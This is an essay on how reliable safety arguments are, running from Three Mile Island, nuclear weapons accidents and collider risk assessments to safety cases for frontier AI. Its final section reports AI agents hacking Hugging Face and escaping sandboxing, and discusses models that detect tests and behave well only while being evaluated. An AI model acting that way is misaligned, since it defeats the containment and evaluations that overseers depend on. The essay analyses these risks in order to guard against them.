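Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, which blocked the water. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling.

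The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The plant had added a light to the control panel after an earlier incident, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor, which needed it. But the operators cut the flow back because they took a high gauge reading to mean that the cooling system was becoming too full, which they were trained to avoid. Steam was actually pushing up the reading while the core lost water. The designers had not foreseen that steam could mislead operators in this way. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the staff closed another valve to stop the leak, but more than half of the core melted.

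Perrow counted four failures: the pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and the new indicator. Three had happened before, and he thought the staff could easily have dealt with any of the four on its own. The plant had added the indicator for safety, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had learned to do.

A better system for sharing lessons might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the company that built both reactors warned that this could be dangerous, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time. So at least part of the combination of failures was already known. The containment building also worked, keeping in most of the radioactive material.

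Perrow himself thought system accidents were much rarer than preventable accidents caused by a failed component. He did not count *Challenger*, Chernobyl or the Bhopal chemical disaster as system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. His theory therefore explains few of the best-known disasters. But he also thought that avoidable accidents would continue because of pressure to produce and inquiries that blame operators.

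Perrow also gave reasons for hope. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of a disaster like Bhopal for decades, but only one such disaster had happened, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind and an unwarned population nearby. The US government counted 17 releases in twenty years that could have been as bad in other conditions. A contagious disease depends less on such conditions, because infected people carry it to new victims. Perrow was also reassured that the computer failures at the start of 2000 stayed local. He inferred that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, though extensive repairs beforehand had helped.

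### What extra layers are worth

Engineers usually protect a dangerous system with several safeguards, so that if one fails, another can still prevent an accident. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that this also lets them claim levels of reliability they could never establish by testing. If a component fails one time in 10,000, two independent ones should fail together one time in 100 million, and engineers can calculate that figure without running 100 million trials.

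But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several safeguards at once, and even a small chance of one changes the result greatly. Suppose that a common cause defeats every safeguard in 5 percent of emergencies, and that in the other 95 percent each safeguard fails independently one time in ten. The chance that all n safeguards fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

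| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Three safeguards fail together about fifty times as often as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. They still cut the chance of failure from 14.5 percent with one safeguard to 5.1 percent. A fourth adds almost nothing, however, and adding more can never bring the figure below 5 percent. Halving the chance of the common cause would help far more, reducing the failure rate of three safeguards to about 2.6 percent.

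The 5 percent in this example is invented, and engineers rarely know the real figure. They may not even have thought of what could cause the failure. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted when the aircraft descended out of the ash. In 1989, an engine exploded on a DC-10 and disabled all three hydraulic systems, even though the manufacturer had given them separate pumps and differently designed power sources.

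Identical backups make the problem worse. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its guidance computer shut down because the software produced a number too large for it to handle. The identical backup computer shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Backups with different designs can help, but their failures may not be independent. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

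Backups also need something to detect a failure and switch them on, and that mechanism can fail too. Duplicating it would require another mechanism to choose between the duplicates. Downer notes that critics object to the way engineers and regulators use redundancy in calculations, and rarely to redundancy itself.

### The test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on US nuclear weapons. He compared it with high-reliability theory, which holds that organisations can run hazardous technologies with very few accidents if they train people well, learn from experience and prioritise safety at every level. American nuclear forces seemed to support that view because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan looked for accidents and near misses that had stopped short of one.

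One such failure occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear on the fence that he mistook for a saboteur, and the base alerted others in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm gave the signal for a Soviet attack, and pilots started their engines. As Sagan recounts in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, a commander telephoned Duluth to check, then stopped the aircraft by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. The alarm against sabotage had almost launched interceptors whose pilots thought a nuclear war had begun.

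A precaution against false alarms could have caused one in January 1968. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack was the cause. One of these bombers crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board, scattering radioactive debris. If it had hit the radar station instead, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, as it might in an attack. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

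Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Perrow reports that Sagan added that organisations often failed to learn from accidents because military units had their own interests to protect. But Sagan did not think these organisations incompetent. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that they had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

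His evidence shows that dangerous interactions occurred, including some that safeguards helped to cause. It is weaker evidence of how likely a nuclear explosion was. Anyone who looks for near misses will find some, and each one ended without disaster because something or somebody stopped it. Supporters of high-reliability theory can fairly count the commander at Volk Field as part of the system.

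### Goldsboro

The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, has the same two sides. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up in flight and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Less than three years earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because this type of weapon had four separate control mechanisms. Their assurance appears in documents from the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

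A single cause, the breakup of the aircraft, defeated several of the safeguards in the first bomb. The bomb could not power itself until a crew member removed a safety pin by pulling a cord in the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the pin. The bomb's generator started, and its pressure switches, parachute and timer operated in sequence as they would have in an attack. When the bomb hit the ground, its impact switch sent the firing signal. One remaining switch, still set to "safe", prevented an explosion of about four megatons.

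The impact turned the second bomb's corresponding switch to "armed", but it also damaged the switch's contacts. That bomb's parachute had not opened either, so the timer had not started the high-voltage battery. The first bomb had gone through the rest of the firing sequence, but its switch had not moved, which kept it from detonating.

In an internal film, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on the safety of American nuclear weapons, said of the accident that some people could say the bomb had worked as designed, while others could say that all but one switch had operated (Wellerstein, 2013, *The final switch*). They added that this type of switch had operated by accident in some thirty other incidents. In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States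 and catastrophe (Vermont Public, 2013, *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*).

In the self-published article *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, Maggelet (2013) disputes that the bomb was one step from exploding. He points out that two crew members had to send power from the aircraft before the switch could turn. That was the intended procedure, but it does not explain the thirty accidental operations or the second bomb. Still, the chance of an explosion at "one switch away" depends on how often the switch would hold in a crash, which nobody knows. If it would hold in 999 crashes out of 1,000, the bomb was quite well protected, but if it would hold in only half, the country was very lucky.

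The armed forces wanted bombs that would reliably explode on command, so designers could not keep adding locks until the danger disappeared. In the late 1960s, a review set a standard of no more than a one in a million chance of accidental detonation each year across the arsenal. But in the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that for some accident conditions they could not show how unsafe a weapon was. Officials accepted gradual improvement on the grounds that no bomb had gone off. The National Security Archive records that the Defense Department agreed in principle to Sandia's recommended changes in 1979, eighteen years after Goldsboro.

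### When extra protection backfires

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards might make the sites less secure. He described three ways additional protection can backfire, in passages reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

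An extra component can become a common cause of failure. Adding engines to an aircraft makes it more likely that at least one keeps working, but also that one explodes or starts a fire that destroys the others. Sagan's illustration assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would do this. If each engine also fails on one flight in 1,000, and any one working engine can keep the aircraft in the air, the expected number of crashes per 1,000 flights is 1 with one engine, about 0.8 with two, about 1.2 with three and about 1.6 with four. Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave its 777 two engines. Similarly, adding a guard to a security force creates the risk that the new recruit is working for the terrorists.

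Unlike machines, people such as guards and inspectors may also do less when they expect others to make up for it, which Sagan called social shirking. Norman (2004) suspected in *With safety and security, more can be less* that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, yet nobody noticed that some switches were upside down. He may be right, though a smaller group could have missed them too.

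Sagan's remaining mechanism was overcompensation, a form of risk compensation in which organisations take more risk because they trust their backups. He applied it to *Challenger*. The joint that leaked had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the cold had stiffened both. Thiokol's managers initially supported postponing the launch, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that NASA and Thiokol had followed their usual rules for acceptable risk and that the engineers lacked the data those rules required. Both accounts may be partly right, and we cannot tell from a single launch how much the second seal influenced the decision.

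How often these effects outweigh the benefit of extra protection is an empirical question. Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that there were no public data on how strong these effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the chance that the force stops an attack is as follows:

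| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

So whether a larger force is useless or nearly perfect depends on the assumption about shirking. Bunn found the collapse to zero implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces. He also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster. He recommended using mock attacks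 to measure how well forces of different sizes perform.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltrators could make security decline as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results depend on assuming that the capacity to vet and supervise guards stays fixed as managers hire more of them. Where that is the problem, the remedy is to expand vetting along with the force rather than give up on guards.

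Norman added that if safeguards make it harder to get work done, the most dedicated employees will defeat them, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Better vetting would not solve this problem, because these employees may be loyal and well trained. A designer therefore has to make the safe way of working reasonably convenient.

### Plans that reassure

Some precautions are little more than plans for a disaster that nobody has experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" when organisations use them to promise control without good evidence that the plans would work. He thought they served mainly to reassure the public and the organisations themselves.

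One of his cases was American planning to protect civilians in an all-out nuclear war. Under plans from around 1980, people would leave likely target cities for the countryside in the days before an attack. The plans assumed days of warning and enough roads, fuel and food for tens of millions of people. Planners drew on experience with hurricanes and other peacetime disasters. But undamaged regions can send help after a hurricane, whereas a nuclear war might leave no region able to do so.

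According to his publisher's summary, Clarke believes such plans "have no chance to succeed". That seems too strong if success includes saving some people. An evacuation that reached one city in ten could save many lives if the warning came in time. The plan becomes dangerous when officials use it to justify something they would otherwise avoid, such as running a greater risk of war because they believe the country could recover. Perrow worried about this use of fantasy documents, which he thought helped organisations persuade regulators, politicians and the public to approve risky activities.

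### The reply from aircraft carriers and control rooms

The main reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1980s they began to study organisations that seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than expected for the kind of work they did. On an aircraft carrier, for example, jets land within about a minute of each other on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people. Many of the crew are young and many leave each year, yet major accidents are rare.

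The researchers attributed this to how the crews worked. Several people watched each landing and talked constantly, so that one could catch another's mistake. Anyone on deck who saw a hazard could stop the landing, whatever their rank. In air traffic control, when one controller's screen became crowded, colleagues gathered round to look for conflicts the controller might miss. La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how such organisations followed their formal hierarchy in quiet periods but let the people with the relevant skill take charge when the work became intense.

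These organisations seemed to switch between centralised and decentralised working as the situation required, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma about central control. The researchers also differed from Sagan on redundancy. Downer notes that Rochlin and his colleagues treated it as a key strategy of reliable organisations and criticised managers who cut it in the name of efficiency.

The two schools still disagree about what this evidence shows. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become safer partly because separation rules and narrow routes had made it less tightly coupled. If so, its record supports his advice to redesign systems. His opponents could answer that people in the organisation made and enforced those rules. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, so its studies cannot show how many others had similar habits and failed anyway. Carrier crews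 get thousands of landings to learn from, while Sagan found that nuclear organisations often learned little from their few accidents.

La Porte said his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident, and objected that Sagan had made it sound too optimistic. That narrows the dispute but does not end it, because Perrow thought that even a rare accident might be too many for the most dangerous technologies. A good safety record cannot easily settle the matter, because fifty years without a catastrophe would be likely at very different accident rates. A system that had a catastrophic accident once in 200 years on average would still have a 78 percent chance of getting through fifty years without one. At a rate of once in 10,000 years, the chance would be 99.5 percent.

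## The case that safety assessments are less certain than they look

A clean record cannot show that a catastrophe is rare enough, so people who want to run a dangerous activity often commission a safety assessment, which is an argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. Assessments often include a probability of catastrophe. Some give extremely small ones, such as one in a billion, but the experts who write these assessments make mistakes far more often than that.

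### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report gives the probability of a disaster only if its own reasoning is sound. To find the probability of the disaster itself, one also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning is flawed. The three researchers, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a standard formula from probability theory:

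P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

X stands for the disaster happening and A for the argument being sound.

- P(X) is the overall probability of the disaster.
- P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound.
- P(X|¬A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed.
- P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is flawed.

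Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 too. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident.

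The same correction applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, but the second half of the formula remains. The correction matters mainly when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Adding one in a million to a 10 percent risk changes almost nothing, and few people would worry about an extra one in a million chance of a house fire.

The result depends heavily on P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Many bad arguments have true conclusions, so an activity may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If a reader put that chance of disaster at one in a million, the corrected figure would be about two in a billion, and the report would be nearly right. So the formula alone cannot establish that a risk is much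 larger than reported. But anyone who relies on a figure of one in a billion needs a reason from outside the report to think that the activity would probably be harmless even if the report were wrong.

### How often arguments fail

There are no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked for evidence elsewhere, including a 2007 study of a large biomedical research database. The study found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. Its statistical model suggested that they would have retracted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues regarded retractions as a lower limit on serious flaws, because many bad papers are never withdrawn. They acknowledged that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than biomedicine. Some retractions are for misconduct, though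 62 percent of those between 1982 and 2002 were for honest mistakes.

Ord and colleagues used drug errors in hospitals to estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Across several studies, staff made errors in a median of about 5 percent of the doses they gave, and between 15 and 40 percent of these errors involved the wrong amount. So staff got the amount wrong roughly 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on it. Ord and colleagues thought that risk analysts, who have more time to check their work, were probably more accurate, but not by many orders of magnitude. They suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. This is a guess by analogy, and reviewers may catch some of the mistakes. But even in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results in a random sample of papers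 had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

An argument can also fail because its theory or model is wrong, even if its calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues distinguished these three parts. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start from a theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies they think matter, and then calculate the chance of a collision. The probability that the argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If each is 99.9 percent, the argument still has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

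NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units, while NASA's software used metric ones.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 relied on a faulty model. Its designers were expert physicists who knew the experiment was dangerous, but they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which contributed much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

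In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat inside the Earth, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error in his theory.

### The collider at Brookhaven

Particle physics has produced some of the most carefully argued assessments of existential risk. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Newspapers reported fears that it could destroy the Earth.

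The scenario physicists examined most closely involved "strangelets", lumps of hypothetical matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek had drawn attention to strangelets by calling their production "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", although he did not think a disaster plausible. The laboratory's director then asked him and three other physicists to review the danger, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

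Part of the case for safety came from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. They have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) based its argument on stars instead. If cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets in space, some would end up inside new stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, the paper calculated that the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

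In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, converted these limits into expected deaths by multiplying them by the world's population, then about six billion. The limit of 2 in 100 million allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. He stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct. But he thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a limit that allowed 120 expected deaths was not reassuring by itself.

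He also found elementary mistakes in how the physicists described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit on the risk, 2 in 100 million every ten years, adds up to one expected catastrophe over that time, so it was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, Wilczek and his colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the reassuring descriptions and lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000.

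By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original review. As far as he knew, Brookhaven had not sought authorisation again. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

Kent's paper also contained a mistake. For twelve years it gave the most cautious limit as twice the correct value, until Johnson queried the figure and Kent corrected it in 2015. The mistake didn't affect his conclusion, but no one caught it before publication, even though the paper was about this kind of calculation.

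### How small a risk would be acceptable

Kent complained that physicists and administrators were choosing their own safety standards after they had planned the experiment. He took an alternative from British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk from a disposal site until it was below one in a million. Accidents at these sites would usually kill fewer than ten people, so Kent took five as typical and scaled the risk down for a disaster that would kill six billion. This gave a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and he argued that an acceptable risk should be well below it. If future generations counted equally, the limit fell to about 10⁻²² a year.

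It is hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is that low. If a safety report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion to meet even the first limit. Kent considered the objection that his standard would stop many activities besides collider experiments, and thought it premature without specific examples. He accepted that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but said that its supporters should then argue this openly and stop calling the risk negligible.

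Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had discussed a more lenient standard. Under this "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid, which Kent put at around one in a billion a year. He replied that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that this added little to the natural death rate. This is a good objection to accepting a risk just because it is smaller than the asteroid risk, but it does not establish what the limit should be.

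### The argument from theory

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues replied in the revised *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that physics alone was enough to exclude the disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in large quantities, and small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm. The strangelets would also have to be negatively charged, because ordinary nuclei would repel positive ones, and the collider would have to be able to make them. They considered each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why the last would hold. Theory suggested that collisions at RHIC were even less likely to make strangelets than those at earlier, less powerful machines.

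The reviewers also objected to worst-case reasoning of the kind Kent used. Kent (2000) had played devil's advocate in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He suggested, for example, that only collisions between very heavy nuclei might make dangerous strangelets, in which case the survival of the Moon would prove little, or that strangelets might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before they could reach a star. The reviewers replied that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They added that a hypothesis which made the evidence from the Moon useless would not make the collider any more dangerous.

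The reviewers were probably right about the collider. Kent himself noted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing, and he did not try to refute them. But showing that the probability of disaster is as low as one in a trillion requires extraordinary confidence in the theory. If the four conditions were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of being true, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million, which still amounts to 60 expected deaths. The conditions also all depend on the same theory of the forces between quarks, so they may not be independent. The reviewers considered that theory fully established but acknowledged that physicists could use it only imperfectly to predict complicated phenomena.

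The argument from exploding stars was more fragile. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, vastly higher than the probability of disaster that the argument allowed.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only study the question on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth whether the danger was large or small. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, a much stricter limit than Dar and colleagues had given. Specialists had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, although correcting it did not reveal a danger. The correction also depends on a complicated model of when planets formed, which could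 be wrong.

### Whether doubt cuts both ways

Ord and colleagues accepted that, in general, a mistake in an argument could as easily make a risk look too large as too small. But a reported risk of one in a billion could be far too low and only slightly too high. If half of all flawed arguments conceal no danger and the other half conceal a 2 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the average risk across flawed arguments is still 1 in 1,000. When a disaster is reported as almost certain, doubt about the argument lowers the estimated risk instead.

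Another objection is that there will always be some chance of a mistake, so no argument could show that anything is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that combining independent arguments can reduce this chance. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

Some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would create a black hole that consumed the Earth. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several reasons not to worry. Any such black hole should evaporate almost immediately. If it did not, it should also keep its electric charge, and the evidence from cosmic rays would then apply more directly. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and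 neutron stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one of these arguments would not invalidate the others.

Arguments, like backup engines, can fail from a common cause, and a shared assumption is a likely one. If one flaw in ten affected both arguments in the earlier example, the chance that both fail would be about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million.

Shared interests may also make safety assessments less certain than they look. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, described how the safety case for the LHC changed as physicists learned more. In 1999, they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes, but two years later theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. All five members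 of the safety group that CERN set up in 2007 came from its own theory division, and in 2010 a CERN physicist called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson did not infer that the LHC was dangerous, and CERN could fairly reply that it was right to strengthen its argument after criticism.

Independent checking also works less well if everyone overlooks the same thing. In 2007, an LHC magnet built by Fermilab, an American laboratory, burst during a test. Fermilab's director said that engineers had missed a simple balance of forces in the design and again in four reviews.

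Ord and colleagues thought CERN needed further analysis before it started the LHC. Suppose people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified such confidence. Many physicists would presumably have called 0.15 percent absurdly high for such a speculative disaster, but that was a separate judgement that needed its own defence.

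Ord and colleagues did not think their reasoning forbade trivial acts such as dropping a pencil, because without a plausible way for the drop to cause a disaster, refusing to drop it is just as likely to cause one. They also applied their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that the argument was wrong and readers should accept reported risks at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in 10 million.

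### When an assessment becomes permission

Doubts about a safety assessment usually support more caution about the activity, rather than the view that precautions cannot be trusted. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster without any precautions. A report says that a new safeguard reduces this to 1 in a million, but there is a 10 percent chance that the report is wrong and the safeguard does nothing. The risk with the safeguard is then about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high as the report says but a tenth of what it would be without the safeguard. If the experiment will go ahead in any case, the laboratory should install the safeguard.

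But suppose the laboratory would have cancelled the experiment at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and goes ahead only because of the report. It has then accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster instead of none. The safeguard is as effective as before, but the danger comes from using the assessment as permission, much as officials might use one of Clarke's reassuring plans.

A risk figure quoted for the first atomic bomb test may have had no calculation behind it. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime bomb project, had told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation to support such a figure. The scientists' surviving analysis gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite,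 but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up. The decision to go ahead was safe because the physics was right, and the figure did not make it any safer.

Doubt about an assessment can count against a precaution in one other case, when the precaution itself has been assessed as harmless. Someone who distrusts a safety report on a collider should be just as wary of a report that Drexler's shield of nanomachines could never attack the biosphere.

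### Safety cases for AI

Some AI developers have begun to use "safety cases", which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In sketches of possible safety cases, the AI company Anthropic conceded that a mathematical guarantee of safety was "probably infeasible". It wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Like a physicist's limit, this one would have to be corrected for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

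OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already uses safety assessments to decide whether it can release a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends the necessary safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. If the leaders wrongly conclude that the safeguards are sufficient, the company may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

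*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. AI developers have no theory for predicting what their next model will do that compares with the well-tested theory physicists can use to assess a collider.

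Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of what their AI agents did. A manager's approval would depend on the safety case being right, but the automatic stop and the records could reduce the danger even if the safety case were wrong.

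Giving several managers a veto makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake. But they would work for the same company and read the same document, so their judgements would not be fully independent. A model that can detect tests could also mislead all of them by behaving well only during tests. OpenAI's guidelines partly anticipate this, since they recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds for blocking a model on that basis.

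One of OpenAI's assumptions failed in July 2026, when its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means confining a model to an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before each new stage of development. The company also reported that it had paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that its assessments can lead it to hold back a model, but one such case does not show how many dangerous models would pass.

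Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, did not know whether the September proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warned that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers were now appearing during development as well as after release.

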